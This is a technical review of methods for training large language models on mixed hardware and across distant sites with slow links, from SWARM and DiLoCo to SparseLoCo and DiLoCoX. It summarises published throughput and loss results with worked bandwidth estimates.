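*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) has no fixed plan for dividing the work. It is designed for training on cheap cloud machines that have different GPUs and ordinary network connections, and that the provider can take back at any moment. A normal pipeline stops if it loses one of its chips.

In SWARM, several chips hold the same stage of the model. Small routing programs send each portion of data through the stages, choosing the chip at each stage with the least total processing time so far. A chip that is twice as fast therefore gets twice as many portions. If a chip doesn't respond, the program sends the portion to another chip in the same stage. Once the chips in a stage have accumulated enough gradients, they average them and update their weights.

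A stage can still become a bottleneck if it loses too many chips. Every five minutes, SWARM compares the queues and moves a chip from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads the current weights. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of records of cloud machines joining and leaving. The system achieved 96% of the best possible throughput with these moves and 83% without them. By the last hour, throughput without the moves had fallen to 45% of the best possible.

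SWARM can use slow links because computation grows faster than communication as a model gets wider, which Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result sent to the next stage has only n² numbers, so doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the data sent by four. In most of a language model's layers, doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic per token and doubles the data sent to the next stage. In both cases, the amount of computation per number sent doubles.

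They checked this on V100s with links of 500 megabits per second. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 82% of the time with layers the size of GPT-3's. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of links between continents, cut these figures to 3% for the small layers and 60% for the large ones. An H100 would compute a layer several times faster than a V100, so it would spend more of its time waiting on the same link.

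The law applies to the activations that pass along a pipeline. Chips that hold the same stage must also exchange gradients, and this traffic grows with the number of parameters. In a test with four GPT-3-sized layers on 16 V100s, the batch was so large that processing it took 168 minutes, while combining the gradients took 7.

Ryabinin and colleagues also trained a language model on 400 T4s, low-power Nvidia GPUs, for about four weeks. The model had 1 billion parameters, but groups of layers shared weights, so it needed as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion. Its loss fell at a similar rate to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s.

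They then measured how fast mixed chips could process samples with the same model. The 400 T4s alone handled 17.6 samples per second, the 56 A100s alone 16.9, and the two groups together 27.3. The combined speed is 79% of the sum of their separate speeds, but only 61% of what they estimate the two groups could do with a perfect network. For a standard model without shared weights, the mixed fleet again reached about 80% of the sum, but only 30% of the perfect-network figure. Most of that 70% shortfall came from the network rather than from mixing chips, since the A100s alone reached only a third of their potential.

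### What balancing cannot fix

Chips with similar speeds can have very different amounts of memory. *Poseidon* (2026), which presents another planner for mixed clusters, lists the RTX 4090 gaming card at 330 trillion FLOP per second and the A100 at 312 trillion, but the gaming card has 24 GB of memory and the A100 has 80 GB. A chip that runs short of memory can discard its activations and recompute them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more for the same gradient. The developer can also spread each layer over more chips, which adds traffic between them.

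Older chips may also lack newer number formats. H100s can calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit numbers, but A100s have no FP8 hardware. Adding 3,000 A100s to 1,000 H100s that would otherwise train in FP8 raises the rated speed by 47%, half the gain at 16 bits. Each chip could use its own best format, but then different parts of the run would round numbers differently.

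Chips from different makers can round differently even in the same number format, because they add numbers in a different order. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types, and the loss differed from an A100's by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%. These results are reassuring, but 300 steps is a short test. Qi and colleagues assume that the makers' software is precise enough and leave the effect on training to future work.

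Exchanging data between different makers' chips is also difficult. Nvidia's library for exchanging data between chips works only with Nvidia's chips, and Huawei has its own. The usual workaround, copying data through the host computer's memory, is slow. Tang and colleagues wrote software that lets unlike chips exchange data directly and found that it cut message delay about tenfold on average. The effect on training was much smaller. In the 1,408-chip test, copying through the host's memory instead made each training step 10% longer.

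*HetCCL* (2026) reports similar gains from direct exchange, 10% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A mixed cluster of four servers was 56% faster than two Nvidia servers and 64% faster than two from another maker. If it had two of each, it reached about 80% of their combined speed. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), a mixed run reached 94–98% of the speed of an Nvidia-only one. The AMD chips were nearly as fast as the Nvidia chips in that test, so it shows that the two can communicate well but provides little evidence about dividing work between unequal chips.

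Dividing work among unequal chips takes engineering time. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of recommendation models from Nvidia to AMD chips. Adapting the models and software to the AMD chips made training up to 1.5 times as fast as simply porting the Nvidia version. The paper also reports that AI agents have made such porting easier. HetAuto took about 12,800 lines of code, but that code is public, as is the code for Malleus and ETH, so a newcomer could build on existing code. Using only Nvidia chips, even of different generations, would avoid most of the communication trouble, but not the differences in memory and number formats.

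### How much speed mixed stocks have recovered

Most published speed-ups are gains of one planner over another. Five tests better indicate how much of the available speed a mix of chips can deliver.

| Test | Chips | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryabinin and colleagues | 400 T4s and 56 A100s | Sum of the two groups on their own | 79% |
| *HexiScale* | Mixed GPUs, models of 7 to 30 billion parameters | Uniform cluster with the same rated speed | Utilisation gap of 3.5% on average |
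| Li and colleagues | 64 A800s, some of them slowed | Perfect division of the remaining speed | 90–99% |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 chips of three types; 1,024 of four | Sum of separate clusters | 90%; 77% (with larger batches, 109%; 104%) |
| *HetCCL* | Four servers from two makers | Sum of the two pairs, if equal in number | About 80% |

A well-planned mixed stock can therefore deliver roughly 80–95% of what its chips would achieve in separate, uniform clusters. With 10,000 H100s and 31,700 A100s in one place, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 154 to 183 days, compared with 146 days if the work were divided perfectly and 222 if every chip got an equal share. The time is more likely to be near 154 days if all the chips come from one maker, because they share software.

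The estimate requires a large extrapolation. The biggest cluster that Tang and colleagues used had 2,432 chips, about a seventeenth of that stock. Qi and colleagues timed only 30 steps per plan, too few to show the failures and temporary slowdowns of a months-long run. The estimate also assumes that data-centre links connect all the chips. Under proportional shares, every replica still exchanges a full set of gradients at every step, however small its share of the batch.

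## Synchronising less often: from local SGD to DiLoCo, 2018 to 2024

A replica of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,000 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to exchange gradients at every step. According to Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024), links between sites carry 0.2 to 100 Gbit/s, compared with up to 800 Gbit/s between machines in one cluster. One way to reduce the bandwidth needed is to let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges.

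### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, repeats a single update:

x ← x − η × g

Here x stands for the weights, g for the gradient on a random batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In local SGD, each replica repeats this update alone for H steps on its own data. The replicas then average their weights and continue from the average. A set of weights is as large as a set of gradients, so exchanging weights every H steps instead of gradients every step cuts the traffic by a factor of H.

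With H = 1, the method is the same as ordinary training. Two replicas that start from x and take one step end at x − η × g₁ and x − η × g₂. Their average is x − η × (g₁ + g₂)/2, the same result as averaging their gradients first. With H > 1, the replicas compute gradients at different weights from the second local step on, so the two methods give different results.

*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) gives a limit on how far the replicas can drift apart. Their average squared distance from the common average is at most 4η²G²H², where G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a gradient. Doubling H therefore quadruples this limit, while a smaller learning rate lowers it.

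Stich also proved that, in a long enough run, K replicas can learn K times as fast as one, just as in ordinary training, as long as H grows no faster than √(T/(K × b)). Here T is the number of steps and b is the number of examples each replica processes per step. H can therefore double if the run is four times as long, but must halve if there are four times as many replicas.

The proof covers only convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, and a language model's loss is not convex. Stich cites a proof for the non-convex case, but it allows H to grow only with the fourth root of T. A developer cannot use either result to determine whether 50 or 500 steps would be safe for a particular model.

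Most early experiments exchanged weights at least every 20 steps. In 2021, a large study by Ortiz and colleagues on image classifiers concluded that local SGD had trouble at scale.

### One round of DiLoCo

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised H to 500 for language models. They kept the long periods of separate training but changed how the replicas combine their results. Each round has five stages:

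1. All k replicas start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps with an inner optimiser, AdamW. Replica i ends with the weights θᵢ.
3. Each replica subtracts its final weights from its starting weights to get its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + ... + Δₖ)/k.
5. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights, from which the next round starts.

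The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total, u, of past pseudo-gradients, in which older ones gradually fade. *SNOO* (2025), a paper on using the same outer update with a single replica, writes it as two equations:

u ← μ × u + Δ

θ ← θ − α × (μ × u + Δ)

DiLoCo sets the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and the momentum μ to 0.9. With α = 1 and μ = 0, the second equation becomes θ ← θ − Δ, which is the plain average of the replicas' weights. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses these equations to treat local SGD and DiLoCo as versions of one method.

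Every site receives the same Δ and can do the outer update itself, so the method needs no central server. It does need more memory than ordinary training. An ordinary replica stores its weights and two sets of AdamW records, and DiLoCo adds the starting weights and the running total u. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, these five sets take up 2,000 GB, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s even without activations. A site can keep the two extra sets in its host computers' memory, but it still has to hold a full replica.

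### Why outer momentum beats plain averaging

Suppose one weight starts a round at 10, and two replicas finish with it at 9.0 and 9.4. The average pseudo-gradient is 0.8, so plain averaging moves the weight by 0.8, to 9.2. DiLoCo moves it by 1.06 in the first round. If the average pseudo-gradient stays at 0.8, DiLoCo moves the weight by 1.52 in the second round and eventually by 5.6 per round, seven times as far as plain averaging. If the pseudo-gradient keeps changing sign, its successive values largely cancel out in u.

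Larger moves probably help because averaging makes the replicas' progress look smaller than it is. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas pointed in nearly unrelated directions for most of training. The average of eight unrelated pseudo-gradients of equal length is only about a third as long as each one. Momentum accumulates the movement that persists from round to round.

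*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) supports this with proofs for convex problems. An outer learning rate above 1 can make up for an inner one that is too small, and momentum multiplies the outer rate by 1/(1 − μ), so DiLoCo's settings amount to an outer rate of 7. With H fixed, doubling the number of rounds cuts the paper's upper bound on the error from drift by about 37% under plain averaging and by at least half with Nesterov momentum.

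Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. In a simplified problem without noise, outer momentum speeds up learning, and Nesterov momentum works better than ordinary momentum.

But too much momentum can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues show in a simplified model that raising μ reduces how much noise the outer update can tolerate. Adding replicas averages out some of the noise, but the number needed for stability can grow exponentially with H. If each replica's batches are too small, longer rounds eventually make training unstable.

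In experiments, momentum helps. Douillard and colleagues tuned several outer optimisers in 2023 and found that Nesterov momentum worked best, while plain averaging and Adam performed poorly. Khaled and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum also beat plain averaging on models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

### Google DeepMind's tests in 2023

These first tests are mainly of historical interest, because the models had only 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. The main test used the 150-million-parameter model. One replica trained on web text for 24,000 steps, and then eight replicas trained for another 64,000, exchanging pseudo-gradients every 500 steps. The eight trained on different kinds of text, which should make their results harder to combine.

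The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Time and compute are relative to a single replica.

| Method | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training, batch 8 times as large | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
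| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than synchronous training with the same compute and number of steps, while exchanging data 500 times less often. But Douillard and colleagues tuned DiLoCo's outer optimiser and left the inner settings unchanged, so a better-tuned synchronous run might have closed the gap. The last row also shows that the same compute could produce a better model when spent on more steps with smaller batches. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge this loss of statistical efficiency.

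Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Unreliable links also did little harm. When each replica randomly missed half of the exchanges and carried on from its own weights, perplexity rose by 2.1%. In other tests the number of replicas changed during the run, and the final quality depended mainly on the total compute. A hidden operation could therefore lose a site for a while or add one later.

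Adding many sites was less useful. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Each extra replica in these tests also enlarged the total batch. In a simplified model, Agarwala finds that dividing a fixed total batch among more replicas adds noise. A stock of chips split among twenty sites would need more than eight replicas, the number at which returns started to diminish, unless some sites shared a replica.

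The main DiLoCo run used about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 400,000 times larger, so these tests alone are weak evidence of how DiLoCo would perform at that scale.

### How long an exchange takes

A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 GB of pseudo-gradients at two bytes each. In a ring all-reduce, each replica sends 200 GB with two sites, 350 GB with eight, and close to 400 GB with many. Sending 400 GB at 10 Gbit/s takes 320 seconds.

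If a training step takes 10 seconds and H is 100, each replica trains for 1,000 seconds and then waits 320 seconds for the exchange. The run takes 32% longer than it would with instant exchanges. In general,

relative duration = 1 + (exchange time) / (H × step time)

The table gives the relative duration for the same model at three link speeds, assuming 400 GB per exchange.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
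|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Ordinary training, with H = 1, is slow even at 100 Gbit/s. At 10 Gbit/s with these proportions, the 146-day baseline run would take 193 days if H were 100 and 155 days if H were 500. With only two sites, the added time would be half as long. Any statistical loss would add to these times.

*Streaming DiLoCo* includes a more detailed simulation with similar results. For a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps and H = 100, DiLoCo needs an 11 Gbit/s link to keep the chips busy 80% of the time. The formula above gives 13 Gbit/s for two sites. Ordinary data-parallel training would need 324 Gbit/s.

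Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are harder to train this way. DeepSeek-V3 uses about a twentieth of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but its replicas must exchange changes to all of them. With many sites connected at 10 Gbit/s, one exchange would take about 36 minutes. *Streaming DiLoCo* estimates that each training step takes 20.1 seconds, so with H = 100 the exchanges would more than double the length of the run.

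### OpenDiLoCo, 2024

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) of Prime Intellect repeated the main DiLoCo experiment and published their code. Their 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.73 with eight replicas and H = 500. Synchronous training with the same compute reached 13.68, and a single replica with an eighth of the compute reached 16.17.

However, this DiLoCo run matched synchronous training only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas Google DeepMind's had done so by around step 64,000. After 44,000 steps, the model trained with eight replicas was still clearly worse than the synchronous one. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the delay may come from starting with an untrained model.

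On a larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters and four replicas, DiLoCo did not catch up with synchronous training within 44,000 steps. Synchronous training reached a perplexity of 10.52, compared with 11.85 for a single replica with a quarter of the compute. DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125, about four-fifths of that improvement, and 11.14 with H = 500, only about half. The gap was narrowing late in the H = 500 run, so more steps might have helped.

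The abstract of the workshop version of *OpenDiLoCo* concludes that DiLoCo is "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for ordinary data-parallel training, because it uses compute less efficiently over fewer steps. This may matter less in a very large run such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose figures imply nearly a million steps, about eleven times as many as in the longest of these tests. But it is risky to assume that the gap always closes, especially since the larger model had more trouble.

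Jaghouar and colleagues also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model across four sites, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, with eight H100s at each site and links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites trained alone for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then took an average of 300 seconds to exchange pseudo-gradients, so exchanges took up 6.9% of the time. If the sites had exchanged data after every step, at 300 seconds each time, the run would have taken about 38 times as long as the computing alone.

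With four sites and two bytes per parameter, each site has to send about 3.3 GB, which would take 208 seconds over the slowest link. The actual exchange took nearly 50% longer, so estimates based on link speed alone are probably somewhat too low.

### Traffic peaks and slow sites

DiLoCo exchanges data less often than ordinary training, but each exchange is just as large. The link is idle for most of the round, then carries all the data at once while the chips wait. In the example with 100 billion parameters and H = 100, limiting the delay to 5% would require a 64 Gbit/s link that is idle 95% of the time. Later versions send the data in smaller pieces while training continues.

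Sites can have different types of chips, but they also have to wait for the slowest site, because every replica has to finish its H steps before the exchange. If one site had H100s and another had the same number of A100s, each with the same batch size, the H100s would be idle for more than half of the time, since they are about 2.2 times as fast in practice. Even in the OpenDiLoCo test, where all the GPUs were H100s, differences in the host computers slowed some sites and left the fastest one waiting.

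Long rounds reduce the time lost to brief, random delays, because most of the variation cancels out over 500 steps. If step times vary by 5% and the delays in different steps are unrelated, the slowest of 16 replicas would take about 9% longer than average in a single step, but only about 0.4% longer over the whole round. Longer rounds don't help with a permanently slower chip, because it falls further behind at every step.

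A developer could give the slower site smaller batches, but Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that long rounds with small batches can become unstable. Slower replicas could instead take fewer steps, with each site sending its pseudo-gradient when it is ready. Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* and found that outer momentum worked badly with stale pseudo-gradients. They delayed the momentum update and matched each replica's number of steps to its speed. On models with up to 150 million parameters, training then matched the perplexity of synchronous local SGD for the same number of updates and took much less time.

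## Smaller messages and the measured cost of more sites, 2024 to 2026

With DiLoCo, the chips wait while the sites exchange the whole model, which takes 320 seconds in the example with 100 billion parameters and 10 Gbit/s links. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to remove most of the wait and send far less data. By their estimates, a link of about 1 Gbit/s could now be enough for a model of that size. The main remaining drawback of using more sites is then statistical loss, which several studies have measured.

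### Exchanging the model in fragments

In *Streaming DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues made three changes to the original method.

The sites exchange the model in fragments of three layers. The 100-billion-parameter example has 108 layers, so it has 36 fragments. Each fragment still trains for H steps between its exchanges, but the sites exchange the fragments at different times. With H = 100, they exchange one every two or three steps.

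Replicas also keep training during an exchange. Each one sends its pseudo-gradient for one fragment and makes the outer update when the average arrives, a step or more later. By then, training has changed its own copy of the fragment, so it can keep an equal mix of that copy and the updated one.

Finally, the sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough size. Each site uses full precision to add up the numbers it receives.

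The table applies these changes to the 320-second exchange, with H = 100 and 10-second steps. It assumes that all traffic can use 4-bit numbers, including partial sums passed between sites.

| Version | Data per exchange | Time per exchange | Waiting per 1,000 seconds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 GB | 320 s | 320 s |
| With 36 fragments | 11 GB | 8.9 s | 320 s |
| And training during exchanges | 11 GB | 8.9 s | Almost none |
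| And 4-bit numbers | 2.8 GB | 2.2 s | Almost none |

In this simple calculation, fragments make it possible to hide the wait by exchanging data during training, though they don't reduce the total wait by themselves. An 8.9-second exchange fits inside one training step, while a 320-second exchange would take 32. The 4-bit numbers then allow a slower link. At 1 Gbit/s, a fragment takes 22 seconds to send and the next is due after 28, so the link is just fast enough.

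The simulations in *Streaming DiLoCo* give similar results. For a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time takes 391 Gbit/s of bandwidth with ordinary training and 49 Gbit/s with DiLoCo. Sending the model in fragments lowers this to 11 Gbit/s, continuing to train during exchanges lowers it to 5.2, and sending 4-bit numbers lowers it to 1.1. DeepSeek-V3, which has to exchange many parameters it rarely uses, would need about 4 Gbit/s.

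These changes did little harm to learning. Two replicas trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with H = 100 and reached a loss of 2.45, the same as ordinary training. They exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Douillard and colleagues estimate that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

They recommend that an exchange last no more than five training steps, though on a 500-million-parameter model even ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Training during exchanges may be safe only when the model is exchanged in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used a five-step overlap but exchanged the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100 and after about 500 with H = 30.

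Douillard and colleagues also let one of two replicas receive its updates later than the other, as might happen if the sites had different chips. A delay of up to five steps made little difference, but a permanently slower site would soon fall further behind than that.

### Sending only the largest changes

A site can also send only the largest numbers in its update. It then adds the numbers it left out to its next update, a step called error feedback.

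Suppose a replica's pseudo-gradient for two weights is (0.5, 0.3) in every round, and it may send only one number. Without error feedback it would always send the first, and the second weight would never move. With error feedback, both get their turn:

| Round | Leftovers plus new pseudo-gradient | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 for the first weight | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 for the second weight | (0.5, 0) |
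| 3 | (1.0, 0.3) | 1.0 for the first weight | (0, 0.3) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 for the second weight | (0.5, 0) |

After four rounds, the replica has sent all of the second weight's total change of 1.2, and 1.5 of the first weight's 2.0.

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ordinary training, where chips exchange data at every step. Each chip keeps its own momentum, a running total of its gradients, and divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It converts each block into wave-like patterns, as JPEG compression does with images, and sends only the strongest ones. It then subtracts some or all of what it sent from the momentum. With 16 patterns per block, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 55 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB. It also scored slightly higher on three simple benchmarks than a model trained with AdamW.

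But at the same rate, these messages would total about 470 GB over 100 steps for a model with 100 billion parameters, more than a single DiLoCo exchange. Sending two patterns per block would cut the total to about 60 GB.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) combined error feedback with DiLoCo's long rounds. In its method, SparseLoCo, each replica ends a round by sending only the largest values in its pseudo-gradient, roughly 1–3% of them, at 2 bits each. It carries the rest into the next round, reduced by 5% each time.

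SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, but the leftovers do a similar job because they accumulate changes that persist from round to round. When Sarfi and colleagues sent only the largest numbers and kept both the leftovers and DiLoCo's outer momentum, the loss rose sharply. Douillard and colleagues had also found that leaving numbers out harmed the model.

In a test on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight replicas and H = 15, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for synchronous training and 2.76 for DiLoCo. Each SparseLoCo message was 17 MB, compared with 512 MB for DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers. DeMo's best loss was 2.83, which seems inconsistent with its developers' results. Its performance may depend heavily on the settings.

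SparseLoCo also did well on a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its loss was 2.741, compared with 2.739 for synchronous training and 2.803 for DiLoCo.

The saving shrinks as the number of sites grows. Replicas choose different values to send, so in the simplest version every replica must receive every other replica's message. A ring all-reduce never requires a site to send more than twice the size of the model. From the message sizes above, SparseLoCo would lose its advantage over 8-bit DiLoCo at about 60 replicas. With twenty sites and 100 billion parameters, each site would send about 64 GB per exchange, which would take 51 seconds at 10 Gbit/s, though training could continue during the transfer.

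### DiLoCoX at 107 billion parameters

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, tested a similar combination on a much larger model, with 107 billion parameters. They trained it on 160 A800s and used software to limit the links between replicas to 1 Gbit/s. The replicas exchanged compressed pseudo-gradients, initially every 125 steps, and applied each average one full round late so that training never had to stop.

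| Version | Tokens per second | Loss after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronous training | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |
| DiLoCoX without the one-round delay | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| DiLoCoX without its adaptive compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |

DiLoCoX was 357 times as fast as synchronous training on the same slow links, but synchronous training is a very weak baseline on such links. At six operations per parameter per token, DiLoCoX's 3,728 tokens per second is only about 5% of the chips' rated speed.

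Qi, Zhu and colleagues describe the difference in loss as negligible, but 4.20 is 7.7% higher than 3.90. The run is good evidence that a model of this size can train over slow links, but it was short and used a small set of Wikipedia articles, which makes it a poor guide to how good the finished model would be.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, made the most careful measurement of how much extra replicas impair learning. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using either ordinary synchronous training or DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight replicas. The DiLoCo replicas synchronized every 30 steps (H = 30). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas.

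For every combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then predicted good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters and trained those models too, with up to four replicas. The table gives the final loss for five of the nine model sizes.

| Parameters | Synchronous | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
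| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

Training with more replicas generally gives a higher loss, but the increase is smaller for larger models. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than with synchronous training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, the loss was slightly lower than with synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

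The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, it fell from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion, then stayed at about 0.3% at 4 and 10 billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that it should have disappeared at around 4 billion. However, the two largest models used predicted settings, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

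Charles and colleagues also fitted one relation to all the DiLoCo results:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Doubling the replicas raises the loss by 0.8%, while doubling the model's size lowers it by 6.6%. The relation averages over all model sizes, so it overstates the penalty for larger models. It gives a 2.4% higher loss for eight replicas than for one, but the measured increase at 2.4 billion parameters was 1.5%.

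Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, the eight-replica model would have to lower its loss from 2.351 to 2.326 to match synchronous training. According to the relation, this would require a model about 11.5% larger. Because the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so the run would need about 24% more compute. The same increase would lengthen the 146-day baseline run to about 181 days. Four replicas at 10 billion parameters would need only about 6% more compute.

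These estimates are rough and may be too low for very large models. The relation assumes that loss can keep falling towards zero, but some loss probably can't be removed however large the model is. As loss approaches that minimum, making up the same difference takes more compute.

The comparison with synchronous training also slightly understates the extra compute needed to train across several sites. DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every model size, so a developer with one large site could use the outer optimiser too. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas would need about 34% more compute than DiLoCo with one.

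### Larger batches or fewer tokens per replica

The penalty arises partly because the replicas share a limited amount of training text. A run on D tokens with a batch of B tokens per step has D/B steps, and each of its M replicas gets B/M tokens per step. Adding replicas therefore either shrinks each one's batch, which makes its updates noisier, or enlarges the total batch, which leaves fewer steps.

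If twenty sites split Llama 3.1 405B's batch of 16 million tokens, each would process 800,000 tokens per step. If each site processed 16 million, the total batch would be 320 million tokens, and the run would have about 49,000 steps instead of nearly a million.

In the relation Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch grows by about 27% each time the number of replicas doubles. Going from one replica to eight therefore roughly doubles the best total batch and cuts each replica's share to about a quarter.

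DiLoCo works better with large batches than ordinary synchronous training does. As Charles and colleagues enlarged the batch, synchronous training did worse than DiLoCo with two and four replicas, and eventually worse than DiLoCo with eight. Larger batches can shorten a training run by keeping more chips busy at once.

Training on more text can also reduce the penalty. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with two and four replicas. The four-replica setup used twice the total batch and half the steps. After 25 billion tokens, the loss was 2.66 with two replicas and 2.73 with four. After 250 billion, the losses were 2.45 and 2.47.

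### Models too large for one site

All these methods still require each site to hold a full replica. With DiLoCo, a trillion-parameter replica would fill the memory of 250 H100s before counting activations, so a site with 1,000 H100s could probably hold one. Much smaller sites would have to share a replica, most naturally by running a pipeline across them.

The sites then have to exchange activations for every portion of every batch. A Llama replica split between two sites would send 4.3 GB in each direction per 6.2-second step, which takes 3.4 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. If ten replicas shared the link, the transfers would take 34 seconds per step.

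Compressing activations is harder than compressing weight updates. A replica can send a missing part of a weight update in a later round, but an activation belongs to a particular piece of text and the next stage needs it immediately. Errors also build up, because each stage works from the distorted output of the one before. *ResBM* (2026) adds that activations seem to have less regular structure for compression to exploit. It also notes that SWARM, the pipeline system for unreliable machines, sent activations at full precision and so left this problem unsolved.

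*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the errors by changing the model so that its activations are restricted to a small set of directions chosen in advance. If a list of 4,000 numbers can vary in only 40 directions, for example, 40 numbers are enough to reconstruct it exactly. The restriction cut traffic by a factor of up to 100. Models with billions of parameters could train over 80 Mbit/s links and learn as well as in a data centre with 100 Gbit/s links.

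*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that a public training run has since used this compression, and describes pipelined training over slow networks as "well established". That description seems fair for models with a few billion parameters, but a restriction that does no harm at that size could still limit a model a hundred times larger.

A developer can use both kinds of compression together. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each pipeline stage, so the machines that hold a given stage exchange updates only with their counterparts in other replicas.

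### A replication with much worse results

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports much more serious damage. The researchers used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers all the main stages of training a chatbot. They trained a 550-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 100, then trained it further on conversations and example answers.

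DiLoCo's loss after the first stage was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of synchronous training. After the later stages, the DiLoCo model scored 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 24% on a set of easy science questions, about what random guessing would give. The synchronous model scored 33% and 44%. Switching to synchronous training after the first stage didn't help, and Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had done lasting damage to the model's internal representations.

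A problem specific to this set-up seems at least as likely. Acker and colleagues describe their loss gap as similar to earlier findings, but Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 with the same model size and number of replicas. The longer rounds probably don't explain the difference, because in *Streaming DiLoCo* raising H from 30 to 100 added only 0.03 to the loss of a 500-million-parameter model with four replicas. Acker and colleagues also took their settings from other studies and don't report tuning them for nanochat.

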